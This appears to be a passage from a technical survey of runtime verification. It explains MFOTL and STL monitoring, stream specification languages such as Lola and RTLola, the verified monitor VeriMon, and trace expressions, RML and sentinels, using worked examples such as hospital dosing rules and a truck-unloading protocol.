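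With the 24-hour limit, the size of the table depends on how many different approvals doctors give in a day. Without the limit, rows would never expire. Basin and colleagues note that a rule with no time limit can require memory proportional to the whole trace, and no algorithm can avoid that in the worst case. If doctors have approved a million different combinations, the monitor must store them all, because a nurse may give any one of them tomorrow.

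MonPoly's finite tables also restrict the formulas it accepts. Taken alone, "no doctor has approved $d$ for $p$" is true of infinitely many pairs, including patients who don't exist. A negated part must therefore be combined with a positive part that supplies the values, as $\mathit{give}(p,d)$ does in the negated rule above. *TimelyMon*, by Reese, Silva and Traytel, lists this and several similar restrictions, which MonPoly and VeriMon share. Designers can often rewrite a rejected formula into an acceptable one, but Basin and colleagues warn that rewriting by hand increases the risk of errors. They also describe an automatic translation, which turns one short formula with a single "since" into three alternatives that would be hard to check by eye.

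Unlike Bauer and colleagues' LTL monitors, an MFOTL monitor cannot always report a violation at the first event that makes it unavoidable. That would require deciding whether any trace can satisfy a given formula, which is undecidable. MonPoly eventually reports every violation of the rules it accepts, but if a rule refers to the future, the report may come later than necessary.

### How far a signal is from its limit

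*Signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, applies time-limited operators to signals such as a temperature $x(t)$. Its basic statements are comparisons like $x < 30$. A yes-or-no verdict on such a statement loses information, because 5 degrees and 29.9 degrees both count as satisfying it. Researchers therefore also assign each formula a number, its *robustness* $\rho$:

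$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(x < c,\; t) &= c - x(t) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \land \psi,\; t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \lor \psi,\; t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\mathsf{G}_I\,\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\mathsf{F}_I\,\varphi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi, t')
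\end{aligned}$$

"Always" takes the minimum because it amounts to a long "and", so the worst moment determines the result. "Eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough. (For signals that vary continuously, the exact definition uses infimum and supremum.)

Suppose the thermometer in the medicine room reads 27, 29, 31 and 28 degrees. For "the temperature stays below 30 degrees", the robustness over these readings is

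$$\rho = \min(30-27,\; 30-29,\; 30-31,\; 30-28) = \min(3,\, 1,\, -1,\, 2) = -1$$

A positive value means that the readings satisfy the property, a negative value means that they violate it, and zero is on the boundary. The size of the value is the margin, here one degree, so if every reading were wrong by less than one degree, the true temperatures would still violate the property. Measurement error could therefore have caused a false alarm if the thermometer is accurate only to two degrees, but not if it is accurate to half a degree.

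On an unfinished run, the monitor can keep the minimum so far, which is 3 after the first reading, 1 after the second, and −1 after the third and fourth. Later readings can lower this minimum but not raise it, so the verdict is permanent once the minimum is negative, as it is after a bad prefix in LTL. The verdict is still open while the minimum is positive.

Robustness is less informative than it may look. A room that reaches 31 degrees for a minute gets the same robustness value, −1, as one that stays there all night. If a formula combines a temperature with a carbon dioxide level, the minimum compares degrees with parts per million, so the result depends on how the designer scales them. Robustness calculated from readings also leaves out anything that happened between them.

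STL has no variables that link one moment or value to another the way $p$ and $d$ link events. Signal first-order logic has such variables, but until recently it gave only yes-or-no verdicts and no tool supported it. *Quantitative monitoring of Signal First-Order logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness value for it and identifies a past-only part of the logic that suits monitoring during a run.

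### Computing with streams

Stream runtime verification drops the idea that a specification must be a logical formula. The designer writes equations that compute output streams from input streams, much as a spreadsheet computes columns. Lola, which Ben D'Angelo and colleagues published in 2005, was the first language of this kind. In the notation of Danielsson and Sánchez (2023), in *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks*, an alarm on the running average of the temperature looks like this:

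```
input  num  temp
define num  count   = count[-1|0] + 1
define num  total   = total[-1|0] + temp
define num  average = total / count
output bool alarm   = average > 28
```

The expression `total[-1|0]` means the value of `total` one step earlier, or 0 if there is no earlier step. For the same four readings, the equations give:

| Step | temp | count | total | average | alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
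| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 | false |
| 2 | 29 | 2 | 56 | 28 | false |
| 3 | 31 | 3 | 87 | 29 | true |
| 4 | 28 | 4 | 115 | 28.75 | true |

Each set of inputs must determine exactly one set of outputs. Lola ensures this by forbidding circular definitions, such as a stream whose current value depends on its own current value. The equation for `total` is allowed because it refers to `total` only at the previous step.

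A monitor can output numbers as well as true-or-false verdicts. In Danielsson and Sánchez's example of a smart building, a monitor in each room converts the temperature into a fire score. The score is 0 up to 1.6 times the room's initial temperature, 1 above twice that temperature, and rises linearly in between. A central monitor treats a score above 0.5 as a fire risk, so a room that starts at 20 degrees counts as a risk once it passes 36 degrees.

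The running average needs only two stored numbers, however long the run lasts, but it makes a poor alarm. After 10,000 readings of 20 degrees, the room would have to produce more than 6,600 readings of 40 degrees before the average exceeded 28. An average over recent readings responds much faster. RTLola extends Lola with real time and makes such windows easy to write. These lines follow the pattern of an aircraft example by Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *StreamLAB*:

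```
input temp: Float
output recent @1Hz := temp.aggr(over: 10min, using: avg)
trigger recent > 28 "Too hot."
```

`@1Hz` makes the monitor compute the average once a second, whether or not a reading has just arrived. Another stream could count the readings in the same window, and a count of zero would show that the thermometer has stopped sending them.

Because the result for a ten-minute window changes only once a second, the monitor can store one subtotal and one count for each second instead of every reading. That makes 600 pairs of numbers, however many readings the thermometer sends. This works for sums, counts and averages, but not for an exact median, which requires the individual readings.

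### Expressive power, memory and speed

The languages overlap more than they used to. MFOTL tools now support counts, sums, averages and medians. Basin and colleagues give an example rule from the Internet Computer, a platform of more than 1,200 machines. The rule counts each machine's log messages over ten minutes and compares the result with the median for the machine's group. It reports a machine whose count lies more than 10% outside the group's recent range. RTLola can now create a separate copy of a stream for each patient or machine. However, Kekatos and colleagues judge stream languages strong on numerical computation but weaker at matching events through arbitrary data, as the dosing rule does. *Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* runs MonPoly and RTLola together for this reason.

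For memory, the main difference is whether the designer can know the limit before the run. In *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) require a memory bound that doesn't depend on the length of the run, since monitors often run on small embedded computers. StreamLAB, an RTLola framework, calculates memory use from the specification in advance. MonPoly offers no comparable guarantee for the dosing rule, because the number of approvals per day isn't known in advance.

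Monitoring time limits takes less memory when the specification doesn't involve data. Aerial, another tool from Basin and colleagues, uses memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of events per second. If the verdicts for two steps are both undecided but certain to be the same, Aerial reports that they are equal and stores only one of them. The user has to accept messages such as "the verdict at step 9 will match the one at step 5".

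How fast a monitor can process events depends heavily on the formula it checks. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues replayed recorded logs to MonPoly on a desktop computer, doubling the speed until the monitor fell behind. One log covered a day of data use in a Nokia research project, at about 100 events per second. For seven of the eleven rules checked on this log, MonPoly kept up at the highest speed tested, about 56,000 events per second, with delays of about a millisecond at most, so its limit may be higher. For another rule, it couldn't keep up even at the original speed. On logs from the Internet Computer, it handled between about 60 and 7,500 events per second for seven rules and failed to keep up for the eighth. A hospital ward produces far fewer events than any of these systems, so speed is unlikely to be a problem there.

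For larger volumes, several computers can share the work. Checking the dosing rule never requires comparing Ana's events with Ben's, so their events can go to different machines. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues similarly split two years of access logs from about 35,000 computers. The logs contained 26 billion events, and 1,000 machines took between 2 and 12 hours to check them after the fact rather than during the run.

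### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

Fast monitors are complicated programs, and Basin and colleagues report that they found and fixed errors in MonPoly over the years. Such an error can be worse than having no monitor, because the hospital would trust a wrong verdict. The group therefore built VeriMon, a monitor they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

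VeriMon's developers proved that its output agrees with the formal definition of MFOTL for the formulas it supports. They described what the monitor's stored tables should contain at each point and proved that every step preserves that description. For the dosing rule, one condition would be that the table holds exactly the approvals from the past 24 hours, each with its latest time. Isabelle then generated the program from the verified algorithm, so nobody had to translate it by hand. Schneider and Traytel (2026) report in *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* that the original proof covers a simplified variant of MonPoly's algorithm. Later versions added and verified many of the missing features and optimisations.

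The proof does not cover the code that reads formulas and logs, or the user interface, which VeriMon takes from MonPoly. If that code misread "24 hours" as "24 minutes", the verified part would check the wrong rule. People also have to judge whether the formal definition of MFOTL matches its intended meaning. The guarantee also depends on Isabelle's code generator, the compiler and the hardware. A proof about the monitor cannot show that the hospital wrote the right rule, or that every dose appears in the log.

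VeriMon is also slower. Reese and colleagues compared it with MonPoly and their own TimelyMon on artificial traces of up to half a million events. All three gave the same verdicts. MonPoly handled longer traces best and VeriMon worst when events were in order and there was no parallel processing. Basin and colleagues attribute VeriMon's lower speed mainly to data structures that the program never changes in place and to layers of abstraction that made the proof manageable but that the compiler cannot remove.

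A hospital could run MonPoly during the day and use VeriMon to recheck the log at night. Developers already compare the two monitors in a similar way. Running both on random inputs exposed several previously unknown errors in MonPoly, and Kekatos and colleagues used VeriMon to cross-check MonPoly's verdicts on recorded runs of language-model agents. The monitor by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel instead explains each verdict with a proof tree, which a separate verified program checks. The monitor itself then does not need to be verified, because the checker can catch a wrong verdict when it occurs.

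## Trace expressions: specifying behaviour as patterns of events

The dosing rule and the temperature limit each state one condition that must hold throughout a run. A protocol, such as the one for unloading a truck, has steps in a fixed order, and several agents may be at different steps at once. A designer can describe parts of this protocol in temporal logic, but only as separate statements about which events must come before others. A trace expression describes the whole pattern of events at once, much as a regular expression describes a pattern of letters.

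Ferrando (2019), in *An Unexpected Journey*, traces the notation back to *global types*, which researchers in Genoa introduced in 2012 to describe conversations between agents. *Constrained global types* followed a year later. They let a designer tie parallel branches of a protocol together, so that an event in one branch is allowed only if a set number of matching steps in other branches accept it too. The dock protocol in Ancona and colleagues' 2015 workshop paper uses this version. The ties made the rules complicated, so Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2016), in *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification*, replaced them with a plain intersection and called the result trace expressions. The same three researchers later added probabilities for runs in which the monitor misses events, in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026).

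### Event types and operators

A trace expression refers to *event types* instead of single events. An event type is a set of events that the designer defines by a condition. For example, suppose a log records that the policeman Marcus drove the prisoner Alice from the jail to room 1. If the protocol only concerns where Alice is, the designer can define a type "Alice moves from the jail to room 1", which includes every such move regardless of the driver or vehicle.

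If $\theta$ is an event type and $\tau$, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are trace expressions, the designer can build the following:

| Expression | Name | Traces it describes |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | empty trace | only the trace with no events |
| $\theta : \tau$ | prefix | an event of type $\theta$, followed by a trace of $\tau$ |
| $\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2$ | concatenation | a trace of $\tau_1$, followed by a trace of $\tau_2$ |
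| $\tau_1 \lor \tau_2$ | choice | every trace of $\tau_1$ and every trace of $\tau_2$ |
| $\tau_1 \land \tau_2$ | intersection | only the traces that $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ have in common |
| $\tau_1 \mid \tau_2$ | interleaving | a trace of $\tau_1$ merged with a trace of $\tau_2$, each keeping its own order |

For example, $(a:b:\varepsilon) \mid (c:\varepsilon)$ describes the traces $abc$, $acb$ and $cab$, since $c$ may come anywhere but $a$ must come before $b$.

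Repetition needs no operator. The designer names an expression and uses the name inside its own definition:

$$\mathit{Talk} = \varepsilon \lor (\mathit{ping} : \mathit{pong} : \mathit{Talk})$$

Here Alice sends a ping and Bob answers, any number of times and possibly forever. The $\varepsilon$ allows them to stop after any answer.

Intersection is useful when a protocol combines several rules. In the alternating bit protocol, Alice sends two kinds of message in turn and Bob acknowledges each one. Alice may not send a kind of message again until Bob has acknowledged the last one of that kind. Ancona and colleagues write one small expression for each rule:

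$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Turns} &= \mathit{msg}_1 : \mathit{msg}_2 : \mathit{Turns} \\
\mathit{Acks}_1 &= \mathit{msg}_1 : \mathit{ack}_1 : \mathit{Acks}_1 \\
\mathit{Acks}_2 &= \mathit{msg}_2 : \mathit{ack}_2 : \mathit{Acks}_2
\end{aligned}$$

Each rule should ignore the events it doesn't mention. The filter $\theta \gg \tau$ does this by applying $\tau$ to events of type $\theta$ and skipping all others. The protocol is the intersection of the three filtered rules. Adding a third kind of message takes one more rule and one more step in $\mathit{Turns}$. Without intersection, the designer would have to spell out the possible orders using prefix and choice, and the expression would grow exponentially with the number of event types.

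### Checking by rewriting

As with an LTL formula, a monitor can check a trace expression by rewriting it after each event. If $\tau \xrightarrow{e} \tau'$ means that event $e$ turns $\tau$ into $\tau'$, the rules are:

$$
\begin{gathered}
\theta : \tau \xrightarrow{e} \tau \;\text{ if } e \in \theta
\qquad
\frac{\tau_1 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1'}{\tau_1 \lor \tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1'}
\qquad
\frac{\tau_1 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1' \quad\; \tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_2'}{\tau_1 \land \tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1' \land \tau_2'}
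\\[1.2em]
\frac{\tau_1 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1'}{\tau_1 \mid \tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1' \mid \tau_2}
\qquad
\frac{\tau_1 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1'}{\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_1' \cdot \tau_2}
\qquad
\frac{\tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_2'}{\tau_1 \cdot \tau_2 \xrightarrow{e} \tau_2'} \;\text{ if } \tau_1 \text{ may stop}
\end{gathered}
$$

In each fraction, the step below the line is possible if the steps above it are. Choice and interleaving also have symmetric rules in which $\tau_2$ takes the step. A step in one branch of a choice discards the other branch, but a step in one side of an interleaving leaves the other side unchanged.

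The last rule depends on whether an expression "may stop", meaning that its traces include the empty trace. The expression $\varepsilon$ may stop, but a prefix may not. A choice may stop if either side may, and an expression built with any of the other three operators may stop only if both sides may.

If no rule applies to an event, the protocol does not allow the event at that point, and the verdict is "violated". There is no rule for $\varepsilon$ on its own, so any event after the end of a protocol is a violation. The rules translate almost line by line into Prolog, the logic programming language the group writes its monitors in.

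### Unloading a truck

Without the positions and times in the workshop paper, the dock protocol looks like this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Parcel} &= \mathit{toTruck}(A) : \mathit{collect}(A,P) : \mathit{toShelf}(A) : \mathit{drop}(A,P) : \varepsilon \\
\mathit{Dock} &= \big(\mathit{arrive}(n) : (\underbrace{\mathit{Parcel} \mid \cdots \mid \mathit{Parcel}}_{n \text{ copies}})\big) \mid \mathit{Discard} \\
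\mathit{Discard} &= \mathit{other} : \mathit{Discard}
\end{aligned}$$

When a truck arrives with $n$ parcels, the protocol continues with $n$ interleaved copies of $\mathit{Parcel}$, so several agents can work at once. $A$ and $P$ are variables for an agent and a parcel. The first event that matches a variable gives it a value, which the monitor substitutes throughout that copy. Each copy has its own variables, because if the copies shared them, the agent who took the first parcel would have to unload the whole truck.

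$\mathit{Discard}$ handles irrelevant events. These belong to the type $\mathit{other}$, which contains every event except the five kinds that the protocol names. When one occurs, $\mathit{Discard}$ turns into itself and the rest of the expression stays the same.

The table below follows the earlier trace in which a4 drops a1's parcel, but adds the missing move to a shelf, so the only mistake is who drops the parcel. In every row, $\mathit{Discard}$ is interleaved with the expression in the last column.

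| Event | Rule | What the protocol still requires |
|---|---|---|
| truck arrives with one parcel | prefix | $\mathit{toTruck}(A) : \mathit{collect}(A,P) : \mathit{toShelf}(A) : \mathit{drop}(A,P) : \varepsilon$ |
| a1 moves to the truck | prefix, $A = a1$ | $\mathit{collect}(a1,P) : \mathit{toShelf}(a1) : \mathit{drop}(a1,P) : \varepsilon$ |
| a1 snores | prefix, in $\mathit{Discard}$ | unchanged |
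| a1 collects p1 | prefix, $P = p1$ | $\mathit{toShelf}(a1) : \mathit{drop}(a1,p1) : \varepsilon$ |
| a1 moves to a free shelf | prefix | $\mathit{drop}(a1,p1) : \varepsilon$ |
| a4 drops p1 | none | violated |

At the last event the expression is $(\mathit{drop}(a1,p1) : \varepsilon) \mid \mathit{Discard}$. An interleaving can make a step only if one of its sides can. The left side requires a1 to drop p1, but the agent in the event is a4. The right side accepts only events of type $\mathit{other}$, which excludes dropping a parcel. No rule applies, so the monitor rejects the trace. It would still reject the trace if a4 had collected p2 and reached a shelf, because a4's copy would then require $\mathit{drop}(a4,p2)$, which doesn't match the event either.

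The example also shows how easily a specification can permit too much or too little. If an agent throws a parcel off a shelf and the designer did not list throwing as a relevant event, $\mathit{Discard}$ accepts the throw. But the arrival of a second truck is a violation, because $\mathit{Dock}$ describes only one truck and arrivals are relevant events.

### Contractive and deterministic expressions

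Some recursive definitions, such as $T = T \lor T$, give the monitor nothing to check. To find the next state of $T$, the monitor must find the next state of one side, which is again $T$, so it never compares the event with a type. Researchers therefore require expressions to be *contractive*, meaning that every endless path through the definition must pass through a prefix. $\mathit{Talk}$ is contractive because the monitor must match a ping and a pong before it reaches $\mathit{Talk}$ again.

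An expression can be contractive and still leave the monitor with a choice. Suppose an agent that collects a parcel may either shelve it or return it to the truck:

$$(\mathit{collect} : \mathit{shelve} : \varepsilon) \lor (\mathit{collect} : \mathit{return} : \varepsilon)$$

After the collection, both branches are possible. If the monitor picks the left one and the agent returns the parcel, the monitor raises a false alarm. It can avoid this by keeping every expression that the trace could have led to, but this set may grow exponentially. A better method is to rewrite the expression as $\mathit{collect} : ((\mathit{shelve}:\varepsilon) \lor (\mathit{return}:\varepsilon))$, which delays the choice until the event that settles it. Ancona and colleagues call an expression *deterministic* if any two expressions that the same trace can lead to describe the same set of continuations. A monitor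 may then follow either one.

Strictly speaking, the dock expression is not deterministic. When a1 moves towards a truck with two parcels, either copy of $\mathit{Parcel}$ can make the step, but this is harmless because the results differ only in the order of the copies. The choice matters if a1 goes to the truck twice and ends up carrying both p1 and p2, because its next move to a shelf could belong to either parcel. If the monitor assigns the move to p1 and a1 then puts down p2, the monitor reports a violation even though the trace fits the protocol.

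Determinism doesn't limit memory use either. Ferrando calls an expression *expansive* if it refers to itself inside a concatenation, an interleaving or an intersection. Such an expression can grow with every event, whereas the table that Bauer and colleagues build from an LTL formula has a fixed size.

### Comparison with LTL

Ancona and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has a trace expression that gives the same three-valued verdicts. They begin with the finite monitor for the formula and write one equation for each state whose verdict is "not yet known". For the door that must stay shut until someone enters a code, only the state Waiting qualifies:

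$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Waiting} &= (\mathit{code} : \mathit{Any}) \lor (\mathit{neither} : \mathit{Waiting}) \\
\mathit{Any} &= \varepsilon \lor (\mathit{any} : \mathit{Any})
\end{aligned}$$

The type $\mathit{neither}$ covers steps with no code and no opening. Once someone has entered a code, $\mathit{Any}$ permits every continuation, which corresponds to "satisfied". No branch covers an opening without a code, so that event is a violation. Because the method builds the equations from the finite monitor, their number can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

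The equivalence holds only for monitoring. If nobody ever enters a code, the run violates the LTL formula, but $\mathit{Waiting}$ includes it. In general, a trace expression that accepts every finite beginning of an endless run must also accept the run itself. No monitor could detect the difference. If infinite runs count in full, neither language can express everything the other can.

For monitoring, trace expressions can describe more than LTL. Suppose one agent sends any number of messages $a$, and the receiver must then send the same number of answers $b$:

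$$\mathit{AB} = \varepsilon \lor \big(a : (\mathit{AB} \cdot (b : \varepsilon))\big)$$

Every $a$ adds a $b$ that the receiver still has to send. After two messages and one answer, the rewriting goes as follows, with the last expression simplified:

$$\mathit{AB} \xrightarrow{a} \mathit{AB} \cdot (b:\varepsilon) \xrightarrow{a} (\mathit{AB} \cdot (b:\varepsilon)) \cdot (b:\varepsilon) \xrightarrow{b} b:\varepsilon$$

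One more $b$ leaves $\varepsilon$, and another after that is a violation.

No LTL formula can do this, because its monitor has finitely many states. If the first agent can send more messages than there are states, two different numbers of messages, say five and eight, must lead to the same state. The monitor then gives the same verdict on six answers in both cases, but six answers are too many after five messages and acceptable after eight, so the verdict is wrong in one case.

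With intersection, a trace expression can also require $n$ events $a$, then $n$ events $b$, then $n$ events $c$. Even context-free grammars, the usual way to define the syntax of programming languages, cannot describe this pattern. Ancona and colleagues first give an expression that compares the $a$'s with the $b$'s and, separately, the $b$'s with the $c$'s. After $aabc$ no continuation can be correct, because a $b$ is missing and the $c$'s have already begun. But each comparison still accepts the events it checks, so the monitor reports the violation only when another event arrives. A second version, which allows no $c$ until all the $b$'s have occurred, rejects the trace at the $c$. How early the monitor reports a violation therefore depends on how the designer writes the property, which is not true of the LTL monitors of Bauer and colleagues.

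### Is the extra power worth the difficulty?

Ancona and colleagues concede in the workshop paper that writing a protocol in their notation "may not be trivial" and that more expressive languages are harder to use. The Prolog program that checks traces can also generate them, so a designer can look for mistakes by listing every trace of, say, six events that the expression allows and checking for unwanted ones. In their 2016 comparison with LTL, Ancona and colleagues say that an implementation and case studies are still needed to establish the practical benefits.

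Trace expressions seem best suited to properties that are already protocols, with steps, alternatives and agents working in parallel. The dock example takes three equations, which someone who knows the work can read. Trace expressions are less suited to a single prohibition such as "the temperature never exceeds 30 degrees", which LTL or STL can state directly without requiring the designer to decide what to do with every other event. The ability to count distinguishes trace expressions from LTL, but not from stream languages such as Lola, which can keep a running total of messages minus answers.

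### Parameters and clock times

The variables in $\mathit{Dock}$ work because the monitor makes a fresh copy for each parcel. A recursive expression has no such copies. If it repeats forever with one variable $A$, the first agent to match $A$ remains the only permitted agent. Ancona, Ferrando and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric Trace Expressions for Runtime Verification of Java-Like Programs*, solve this with a binder, $\langle x; \tau \rangle$, which states where a variable begins and ends. When an event gives $x$ a value, the monitor fills it in throughout $\tau$ and removes the binder. An adapted file-handling example from Ancona, Mascardi and Ferrando (2020), in *Can determinism and compositionality coexist in RML?*, shows why its position matters:

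$$\mathit{Files} = \langle f;\; \mathit{open}(f) : \mathit{close}(f) : \mathit{Files} \rangle$$

After a program opens file 42, the expression becomes $\mathit{close}(42) : \mathit{Files}$. $\mathit{Files}$ contains its own binder, so the program may open file 7 after closing file 42. If the binder were outside the recursion, every later event would have to concern file 42.

$\mathit{Files}$ still allows only one open file at a time. For Java objects that write text, the 2017 paper handles any number at once by sending each event to one of two expressions. Events on an existing object must follow that object's rule, which forbids any use after closing. All other events go to the general expression, which allows the program to create a new object. The expression grows as the program creates objects, which could make the monitor too slow to be useful. In preliminary experiments, simplifying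 the expression after each event kept total checking time proportional to the trace's length in some cases.

*Timed Trace Expressions* (Ciccone, Ferrando and colleagues, 2019) attaches time intervals to event types. In its example, Alice and Bob agree to meet outside a conference between 9:00 and 9:20 and go in together, and Bob may enter alone after 9:20. Arriving by 9:20 and arriving later become different event types, and the rewriting rules stay the same. The intervals are fixed clock times, so designers cannot directly require an answer within 60 seconds of a request, as they can in metric temporal logic.

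This simplicity also leads to errors that are hard to notice. Suppose an event should occur once before second 5 and once between seconds 10 and 20. A designer might define one event type covering both intervals and require it twice, but then two events at seconds 1 and 2 would satisfy the expression. Each interval needs its own type. A designer can also write an expression that no trace can satisfy, for example by requiring an event after second 5 and then another before second 3. Ciccone and colleagues acknowledge that the designer alone is responsible for avoiding such errors. They suggest attaching intervals to parts of an expression instead of event types, which would require changing the syntax and the rules.

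### The Runtime Monitoring Language

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) turns these ideas into a language for software developers. Its compiler translates a specification into a form of trace expression and generates a Prolog monitor from it. Events are data records in the style of JavaScript, and the developer defines event types by the fields that a record must contain. In DIBRIS's *An introductory guide to RML*, from the department in Genoa that maintains the language, the type for adding a value to a queue looks like this:

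```
enq(val) matches {event:'func_pre',name:'enqueue',args:[val]};
```

An event pattern can match a record of a call to the function `enqueue` with the value `val`. The code that produces the records is separate from the specification, so the same specification can check queues written in different programming languages. A typical property is that values leave a queue in the order they entered. Context-free grammars cannot express this property, but Ancona and colleagues report that RML monitors can check it in time proportional to the length of the trace.

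RML enforces determinism automatically. In a choice, a concatenation or an interleaving, the monitor tries the left side first and uses the right side only if the left cannot accept the event. It therefore tracks a single expression and never backtracks. The compiler also rejects non-contractive expressions.

Under the left-first rule, some expressions no longer mean what they appear to mean. For example, "optionally $a$, then optionally $ab$" rejects the trace $ab$, which a reader would expect it to allow. When $a$ arrives, the monitor assigns it to the first part. The second part can then begin only with another $a$, so the monitor rejects the $b$. The expression accepts only the empty trace, $a$ and $aab$. Ancona and colleagues note that a standard Java method for matching regular expressions behaves the same way for the same reason. On the dock, the rule would cause the false alarm about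 the agent with two parcels, because the monitor would always assign the first move to a shelf to the leftmost copy.

In return, the monitors run faster. In benchmarks reported in *RML* (Ancona, Franceschini and colleagues, 2021), the deterministic rules, together with simplification during the run, improved performance significantly.

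## Sentinels that detect failures with timeouts and exceptions

A monitor for the dock protocol can report that a4 dropped a1's parcel, but it does nothing about the parcel. If a1 crashes on the way to the shelf, the monitor doesn't report a violation. A sentinel covers both cases by using timers to detect missing events and running handlers, pieces of code that deal with particular failures.

Staffan Hägg proposed sentinels in *A Sentinel Approach to Fault Handling in Multi-Agent Systems*, at a 1996 workshop in Cairns. In his definition, as quoted by Ancona and colleagues, a sentinel guards particular functions of a system, or guards against particular states, but takes no part in the system's ordinary work. It builds a model of each agent by following the messages between agents, and it can also question an agent directly to inform that model. If something goes wrong, it may exclude a faulty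 agent, change an agent's settings, choose another method for solving the problem or alert a human operator.

Two papers from 2015 replace the sentinel's model of each agent with an explicit protocol. The workshop paper by Ancona and colleagues adds timeouts, exceptions and handlers to constrained global types, the predecessor of trace expressions. *Runtime verification of fail-uncontrolled and ambient intelligence systems*, the journal version by Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, adds the same features to trace expressions. Both papers place the sentinels on top of an existing system.

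### What a sentinel can observe

A sentinel has only the events and a clock, so it must recognise each of the four classes of failure from one or the other.

| Failure | What the sentinel observes |
|---|---|
| Timing | the expected event occurs after its deadline |
| Omission | the deadline passes without the event, which may still occur later |
| Crash | a second, longer deadline also passes without the event |
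| Arbitrary | an event occurs that the protocol does not allow at that point |

A late agent at first looks the same as a crashed one, so Ancona and colleagues initially treat a missed deadline as a timing failure, and treat several in a row as a possible omission or crash. The second deadline should be long enough that if the event hasn't happened by then, it probably never will.

### Alarms and exceptions

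The new constructs take the place of ordinary event types in a protocol. In simplified notation, with $\theta$ for an event type, $\ell$ for a label and $h$ for a handler, they are:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| $\mathit{set}(\theta, \ell, d, c)$ | An event of type $\theta$ starts two countdowns labelled $\ell$, a delay alarm after $d$ time units and a crash alarm after $c$, with $c > d$. Each alarm has its own handler. |
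| $\mathit{check}(\theta, \ell, h)$ | An event of type $\theta$ switches off both alarms if it is on time. If it is late, the sentinel runs $h$. |
| $\mathit{awake}(\ell)$ | The sentinel generates this event itself when a countdown ends, and then runs that alarm's handler. There is one version for delays and one for crashes. |
| $\mathit{exc}(\theta, h)$ | An event of type $\theta$ is exceptional at this point. The sentinel runs $h$ and continues with the protocol. |

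MonPoly detects a missed deadline only when some later event arrives. A sentinel schedules an alarm to serve as that event as soon as the countdown starts, so it can detect the missed deadline even if nothing else happens.

The exception construct lets a protocol include a branch for a forbidden move and the steps that should follow it. A trace in which an agent misbehaves and receives its punishment therefore complies with the protocol as a whole, whereas without the construct the monitor would have no rule to apply to the forbidden move.

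This works only for misbehaviour that the designer has foreseen. Research on business processes, quoted by Ancona and colleagues, distinguishes expected exceptions, which are rare but common enough to include in the model, from unexpected ones, which force someone to redesign the process. For unexpected exceptions, Ancona and colleagues suggest a catch-all branch that matches any event the sentinel cannot otherwise manage. Its handler can only do something general, such as keep the system's vital functions running.

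### Entering the treasure room

The workshop paper's main example is a locked treasure room. An agent who wants to visit it first goes to the key room and must ask the key keeper for the key within 1,000 time units. If the keeper agrees, the agent takes the key, enters the treasure room, leaves it and returns the key. If the keeper refuses, the agent leaves the key room. An agent who enters the treasure room without permission goes to jail for a while. Without the names of the handlers, the protocol is roughly:

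$$\begin{aligned}
\mathit{Start} &= \big(\mathit{set}(\mathit{toKeyRoom}(A),\, t_A,\, 1000,\, 2000) : \mathit{Ask}\big) \lor \mathit{Illegal} \\
\mathit{Ask} &= \big(\mathit{check}(\mathit{ask}(A),\, t_A) : \mathit{Answer}\big) \lor \mathit{Illegal} \\
\mathit{Answer} &= \big(\mathit{accept}(A) : \mathit{giveKey}(A) : \mathit{enter}(A) : \mathit{exit}(A) : \mathit{returnKey}(A) : \mathit{Start}\big) \\
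&\quad\; \lor \big(\mathit{refuse}(A) : \mathit{leave}(A) : \mathit{Start}\big) \\
\mathit{Illegal} &= \mathit{exc}(\mathit{enter}(A)) : \mathit{sanction}(A) : \mathit{remove}(A) : \mathit{jail}(A) : \mathit{release}(A) : \mathit{Start}
\end{aligned}$$

The published listing allows the illegal branch only after a visit to the key room, and it ends after the release. The equations above remove both restrictions because one of the paper's sample traces begins with a move from an ordinary room straight into the treasure room and continues after the release. Like the listing, the equations omit the catch-all's later uses and the branch that would accept alarm events. They also follow only one agent, because the variable $A$ keeps its first value throughout the recursion.

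The three runs below use the paper's deadlines, and the other times are invented. Each run starts when Alice enters the key room at time 0, which sets the alarms for 1000 and 2000.

| Run | Time | Event | What the sentinel should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 600 | Alice asks for the key | switch off both alarms |
| Late | 1000 | the delay alarm goes off | treat Alice as delayed and run the delay handler |
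| Late | 1400 | Alice asks for the key | run the handler for late requests and switch off the crash alarm |
| Illegal entry | 400 | Alice enters the treasure room | run the exception handler |
| Illegal entry | 410 | the sentinel sanctions Alice | check that this is the next step |
| Illegal entry | 420 | Alice is back in the key room under escort | check that this is the next step |
| Illegal entry | 430 | Alice arrives in jail | check that this is the next step |
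| Illegal entry | 1200 | Alice leaves jail | return to the start of the protocol |

If Alice had not asked by 2000 in the late run, the crash alarm would have gone off and the sentinel would have treated her as crashed. A late request does not end the protocol, so the keeper may still hand over the key at 1410. The handlers determine whether Alice's lateness has any consequences.

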